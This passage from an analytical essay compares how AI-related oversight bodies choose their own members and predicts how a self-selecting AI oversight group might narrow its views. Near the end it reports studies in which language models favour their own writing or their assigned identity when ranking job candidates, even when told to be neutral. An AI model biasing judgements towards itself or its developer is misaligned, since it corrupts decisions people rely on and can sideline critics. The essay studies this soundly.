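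Even the 4% is weaker evidence than it seems, because comparing the trustees on field, education, government service, sex and ties involves five comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would. Choosing the traits after reading the biographies makes a striking result even more likely.

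The company's board picked the first five trustees and the trustees picked the rest, so even a real difference between the first five and the rest wouldn't show that the trustees' preferences had changed. AI also became much more important to governments over these three years, which could have led either the board or the trustees to look for people with government experience.

Nobody outside knows who else the trustees could have chosen. Trustees who ignored ties to AI-safety or effective-altruist organisations would choose four people without them 41% of the time if a fifth of the realistic candidates had such ties, but only 6% of the time if half did. The absence of women among the last four is hard to interpret for the same reason. Trustees who ignored gender would choose four men about 6% of the time from a pool that was half women, and about 24% of the time from a pool that was 30%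 women.

New trustees tend to praise Anthropic when they join. Cuéllar credited its leaders with "a genuine commitment to thinking deeply" about what their work means for society. This could mean that the trustees select people who already trust Anthropic, or that consulting Anthropic steers them towards such people. It could also just be politeness, since few people would accept a post and criticise the company in the announcement.

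### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar's departure raises a different concern. After he had been a trustee for about seven months, Anthropic made him its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations. Trustees hold no shares in the company and are paid only for their time, so they gain nothing directly if it makes more money. But the rules evidently allow a trustee to take a job there, and a trustee who wants one has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it.

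His move doesn't show that he had been lenient. He might have decided that he could do more good inside the company, and he left the trust when he took the job. But he was still a trustee when Bernanke joined the trust in July, so someone who became an executive weeks later probably helped choose one of the people who oversee the company. A waiting period before trustees could work for Anthropic would reduce this problem, but it would also deter some candidates.

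### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company that develops OpenAI's models. Formally, the foundation's directors both nominate and approve new directors of the foundation. At the time, they included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and most of the others also sat on the company's board.

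Anthropic's chief executive has a right to be consulted when the trustees choose a new trustee, whereas Altman's board seat at OpenAI gave him a vote. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, was one exception to the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. He led the foundation's safety committee but did not sit on the company's board.

OpenAI's history also shows that a company can influence its overseers without a formal right to do so. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The remaining director and two newcomers formed a new board, which appointed more directors in March 2024 and gave Altman back his seat.

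Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. People with such ties therefore became less common on both bodies. At OpenAI they left after a very public fight, but there was no sign of one at Anthropic. The decline might have an industry-wide cause, such as the damage to the movement's reputation after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. It might also be coincidence, since there are only two bodies to compare.

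### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, including images made with AI. It doesn't supervise the development of Meta's models or appoint Meta's directors. Meta chose the board's four co-chairs in 2020 and then picked the other initial members with them.

Under Meta's 2019 charter for the Oversight Board, a committee of the board selects later members, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. Meta and the public can suggest candidates. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how she decided a case. These rules protect a dissenting member more than Anthropic's one-year terms do.

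| Body | Who proposes new members | Who approves them | The company's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees | Sitting trustees | The trustees must consult its directors and chief executive |
| OpenAI Foundation (from October 2025) | Its directors | Its directors | The chief executive was one of the directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board (2019 charter) | A committee of the board, with suggestions from Meta and the public | Trustees of a separate trust | It may suggest names, and it created and funds the trust |

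Meta's board is slightly less self-electing than the other two because its trustees approve new members, though its own committee still selects the candidates. It has also been more international from the beginning. Of its first four co-chairs, two were American, one was Colombian and one was Danish. Its charter asks for members from different parts of the world, while Anthropic describes the trustees it wants by their expertise. This difference in criteria probably explains the members' nationalities better than the difference in who chooses them.

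## What should be expected of an AI oversight group that picks its successors?

A small permanent group that supervised a very capable AI and chose its own new members would probably come to look varied, but its members would think much alike about AI. This forecast is based on studies of firms, academies and courts, because nobody has yet studied a group like this. Anthropic's trust is fairly similar, but it elects directors and does not supervise the models itself. How far the forecast holds depends mainly on what candidates must believe before the group will consider them.

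Suppose the oversight group has nine seats and can order the developer to stop training a system or to shut it down. Members serve for about nine years, so roughly one seat falls vacant each year, and no owner or regulator can replace the members.

### How many of the conditions would it meet?

Kanter, Rivera and later researchers together describe five conditions that make a preference for similar or familiar people more likely: work that is hard to measure, a need for trust and secrecy, vague criteria, a narrow candidate pool and little outside scrutiny. The first two would almost certainly apply to an AI oversight group. Its work would be hard to measure because if it approves a new system and nothing goes wrong, its members may have judged well or been lucky, and if it blocks the system, nobody finds out what the system would have done.

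Members would also learn about security flaws and abilities the developer had not announced. They would want newcomers who could keep a secret, and the easiest way to be sure of that is to choose somebody a member already knows. Spanish professors strongly favoured candidates they knew even without this reason. Government security vetting could replace some of that personal knowledge, though it would also give the government a say in who may serve.

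The criteria for new members would probably be vague, because hardly anyone has done this job before. "Good judgement about advanced AI" could describe an engineer who has found faults in such systems or a diplomat who has never used one, and each member can think it describes them.

The pool of candidates is growing quickly but is still small. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. A rule requiring eight years of such work would therefore have left at most a few dozen candidates in 2025, many of whom presumably knew each other. Much of the growth came from deliberate recruiting and training. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from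 AI built their own intellectual world outside the universities, so the newer people may have learned from the older ones. But the group could greatly widen its pool by considering people who have investigated air crashes or inspected nuclear plants.

The effect of scrutiny is harder to predict. Journalists would write about every appointment, but they might never see the shortlist or the reasons for rejecting anyone. In that case, as with company boards, their pressure would mostly affect which visible traits the group looks for in new members.

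So the group would meet most of the conditions. We can't infer from this how strong its preference would be, because researchers observed the conditions in different places and nobody has shown that their effects add up.

### Four predictions

The first prediction is that the group will be more varied in sex, ethnicity and profession than in its views about AI. American boards added women until they had about as many as their peers, and the firms Rivera studied took pride in hiring different kinds of people with the same personality. Someone could test the prediction by asking new members and equally qualified outsiders to estimate the chances of twenty specific events, such as a system failing a particular test next year. If the new members' answers were as spread out as the outsiders', the prediction would be wrong. The new members would need to answer before they take their seats, because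 members who have seen the same secret evidence may have good reason to agree.

If the group has to consult the developer about candidates, its membership is also likely to shift towards people the developer finds acceptable. As with Anthropic's trust, the developer could have this influence without a veto, since members may prefer not to argue over one candidate when another seems just as good. Suppose a third of the suitable candidates are known critics of the developer, and consultation makes each critic half as likely as any other candidate to get a seat. The expected number of critics among the nine members falls from 3 to 1.8, and the chance that there are none rises from about 3% to 13%.

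A group that kept appointing people the developer had objected to would be evidence against this. So would a finding that groups that consult the developer appoint as many critics as similar groups that don't. A record with no objections would show little, since members might have stopped proposing anyone they expected the developer to dislike.

The range of views should also narrow slowly over many vacancies. This is the least secure of the predictions, because in several models of succession a majority that favours its own type settles at a mixed membership. Narrowing is still expected here because members choose people who agree with them, and a member who keeps losing votes may resign or be refused another term by the others. With one vacancy a year, the result would take decades to see. The prediction would be wrong if newcomers after thirty replacements disagreed with one another as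 much as the founders had, while opinion among qualified people had not become more divided. The comparison has to include outside opinion because a serious accident could bring everyone's views closer together for good reasons.

Finally, we should expect the group to be slow to admit that its past decisions were wrong. Suppose it approves a system, and evidence of a fault appears three years later, after the members who voted for approval have chosen three new colleagues. They may have taken a candidate's agreement with that vote as a sign of good judgement, much as Rivera's interviewers treated their own careers as the model of merit. The newcomers may also feel grateful to the members who chose them and so be less willing to criticise them. Directors who joined a board under a chief executive were likewise less strict with him.

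A low number of reversals would not establish this, since the group might usually have been right. Outside reviewers could read the same files without knowing what the group had decided, and say which decisions they would reverse. It would count against the prediction if the group reversed as many of these as the reviewers would, or if new members voted to overturn decisions made by the people who chose them as readily as older decisions.

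### What should a member have to believe?

Most of these predictions become much stronger if the group screens candidates for their values, and stronger still if it screens for more than values. Members who have to share a whole outlook can't disagree much about which systems are dangerous or what to do about them.

Effective altruists have argued about this for years, because many of their organisations try to recruit people who are "value-aligned". Cremer (2020), in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, criticises the practice, drawing on her experience of the movement from 2015 to 2020. She accepts that people who agree work together faster. But the movement is trying to do as much good as possible, and nobody is sure what that involves, so it will make mistakes and needs people who will notice them. A group selected for shared values probably also shares assumptions,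 including some its members don't realise they are making.

Cremer thought the movement's hierarchy and its admiration for intelligence made this worse. Members who doubt a leader's decision have to wonder whether they have failed to understand it, and voicing the doubt may make them look slow. This makes fundamental criticism risky, though small criticisms are welcome. The leaders also decide who gets grants and jobs, and people who feel out of place leave or never join.

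Cremer's best evidence of uniformity comes from surveys of members' views on ethics. In 2019, 81% of members leaned towards consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends only on its results, compared with 23% of professional philosophers in a separate survey. She points out that the members could be right, but also that the movement could attract people who already think this way, or that members could all be reading the same things. She acknowledged that she had little data on how much members' views differed on other subjects.

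She also found no clear public definition of "value-aligned". A later critique on the movement's forum, *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, claims that in practice the term means commitment to a particular package of views, well beyond wanting to do the most good. If so, an organisation could be testing candidates' opinions while believing it was testing their values.

Moral convictions and factual beliefs may be especially hard to separate in AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines four practices that hold the field together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It argues that the field's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have fused. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a reading group because she wants to do good, finds the forums through it, takes a job at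 an AI company and keeps reading research on the forums. She would have picked up her concern about catastrophe and her beliefs about how it might happen from the same people, so a group that screened for the concern would often select for the beliefs too.

This doesn't show that AI safety is unusually uniform. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, such as the researchers who work on AI's present harms, and those may be just as close-knit. Physicists also learn from much the same textbooks, and a shared belief can be true.

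One reader who shared Cremer's worry about hero-worship replied that some of her examples showed only the ordinary warmth people express when asking an author questions. A more basic disagreement comes from a commenter on another forum post, *EA is insufficiently value neutral in practice*, who argues that pursuing a bad goal effectively is worse than pursuing it badly, so a movement has to care what its members want. The commenter also thinks the movement should keep to aims that almost nobody disputes, such as preventing human extinction. This is a good argument for screening on aims, but not for screening on anything else.

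### The case for keeping opponents out

An AI oversight group has a stronger reason than a movement to screen new members strictly, because outsiders would gain so much from holding its seats. An AI company could gain billions from a more lenient majority, and a government might want to control the system itself. If a movement admits its opponents, it can split, and the people who still believe in its aims can start again elsewhere. The oversight group's members could not start again if they lost control of the only body able to shut down a dangerous AI.

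Wrongly admitting an opponent is also worse than wrongly rejecting a good candidate. A group that rejects a good candidate can usually appoint another, but an opponent it admits serves for nine years and helps choose his colleagues. If opponents reached five seats, they could keep their majority permanently.

The group could also lose its purpose without anyone plotting against it. Members who think the danger is imaginary may serve honestly but read the safety reports less carefully, or agree to ever shorter reviews. Cremer quotes a similar worry from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which feared that less committed newcomers could dominate the movement and draw it away from the most important problems.

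A simple calculation supports part of this case. Suppose the group starts with no opponents, but 30% of the people it appoints turn out to oppose its purpose, and each member is equally likely to be the next to leave. On average, opponents will first hold a majority, five of the nine seats, after about 61 replacements, or 61 years at one replacement a year. If screening rejects three-quarters of the opponents and nobody else, they make up about 10% of newcomers and take about 2,850 replacements to reach a majority.

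So even a poor screen protects well against gradual, accidental capture, and there is little reason to make it stricter for that purpose. The calculation leaves out opponents who act together, which is the more frightening case. Requiring candidates to share more of the members' opinions would mostly exclude honest people who disagree, because those trying to get in will learn what the members want to hear. However, checking candidates' finances and past employers might find a company's allies.

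The hardest candidate to judge is someone who sincerely wants to prevent disasters but thinks an AI disaster extremely unlikely. Cremer's argument implies that the group needs him, but supporters of a strict screen would say that he rejects the group's mission in practice. It might help to ask him what test results would make him vote to stop a system. If he can't name any that could realistically occur, he is unsuited to the job whatever his values. So is a candidate who can't name any results that would make her vote to approve a system.

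### Where the comparison weakens

None of the firms, academies or courts had power like this. The nearest case is probably China's Politburo, where members may have treated newcomers from their own home town or college as rivals. Members of the AI group might likewise avoid people too much like themselves. They might also choose more carefully than an academy does, since a bad appointment could endanger their own lives. But in theoretical models, a majority guards its control more closely when control is worth more. The evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger.

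Members of the group might also ask an AI to help them choose. That could widen the pool, because a language model can search thousands of published records for qualified people no member has met. But the model's ratings might depend on things unrelated to merit.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. Each model wrote a new summary for the top of every résumé, then compared its version with the original. After adjustment for writing quality, the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to pick their own summary than the original, equivalent to picking it 84% to 91% of the time. In simulated shortlists, candidates whose summaries came from the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than those who had written their own.

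Preferences between models were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Instructing GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text cut its preference for its own writing over human writing from 82 points to 61, and taking a majority vote with two small models cut it to 30.

These models are now old. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on AI-written cover letters. When the models also saw the candidate's CV, they favoured their own letters by at most 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference. In the worst combination of writing models, about two of the 25 strongest candidates for a job lost their places to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters. The study did not compare AI-written letters with human ones,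 the comparison in which Xu and colleagues had found the largest bias.

The judging models also ranked the candidates very similarly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.91. The rankings may all have been accurate, but if they weren't, a second model would have repeated the first one's mistakes, and several oversight groups using different models could overlook the same people.

An experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) is closer to the problem of choosing overseers. Models rated an applicant for a marketing job who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the applicant who praised GPT an average of 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated the applicant who praised Gemini slightly higher. Across these and similar ratings of AI products, the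 models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. Telling them to be neutral barely changed this.

The differences in points were small, and the two models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old. But if newer models behave the same way, a group that used the developer's own model to assess candidates could mark down the developer's critics. This would resemble letting a chief executive sit on the nominating committee, though it could happen without anyone intending it.

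Checking a model for bias once would not be enough. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models and found that the direction of their racial bias in screening résumés had reversed between older and newer generations. Members also should not ask a model whether to use AI at all, because *BiasLab* (2026) reports that the models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring.

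A board that fills its seats with people its members already know may never read a résumé, so all these experiments are only indirect evidence of how it would choose. They are most relevant if the board uses AI to draw up the first list of candidates.

### If the values stop changing

AI might also make an institution's first members much more important than its later ones. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a future with AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that an institution could then store a very detailed account of its values, perhaps as whole artificial minds that could answer questions about new cases. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places would keep this record intact. AI workers could carry out the institution's wishes without ambitions of their own, and if some began to drift,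 the institution could consult a fresh copy that had never had the chance to change. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, nobody could overthrow it, and its values might last for millions of years. This assumes that people learn to give AI the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they think some stability could be good, for example to protect basic human rights.

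An oversight group could make its own outlook permanent with much less than this, by training an AI on its members' past votes and letting it screen every future candidate. A system that exactly reproduced the American academies' choices of 1975 would have prevented their later turn towards electing women. New members normally give a group a chance to correct its founders, but they can't do so if the founders' preferences decide who gets in. Finnveden and colleagues add that an institution's values could become fixed gradually, so members might not know which appointments were the last that could change its course.
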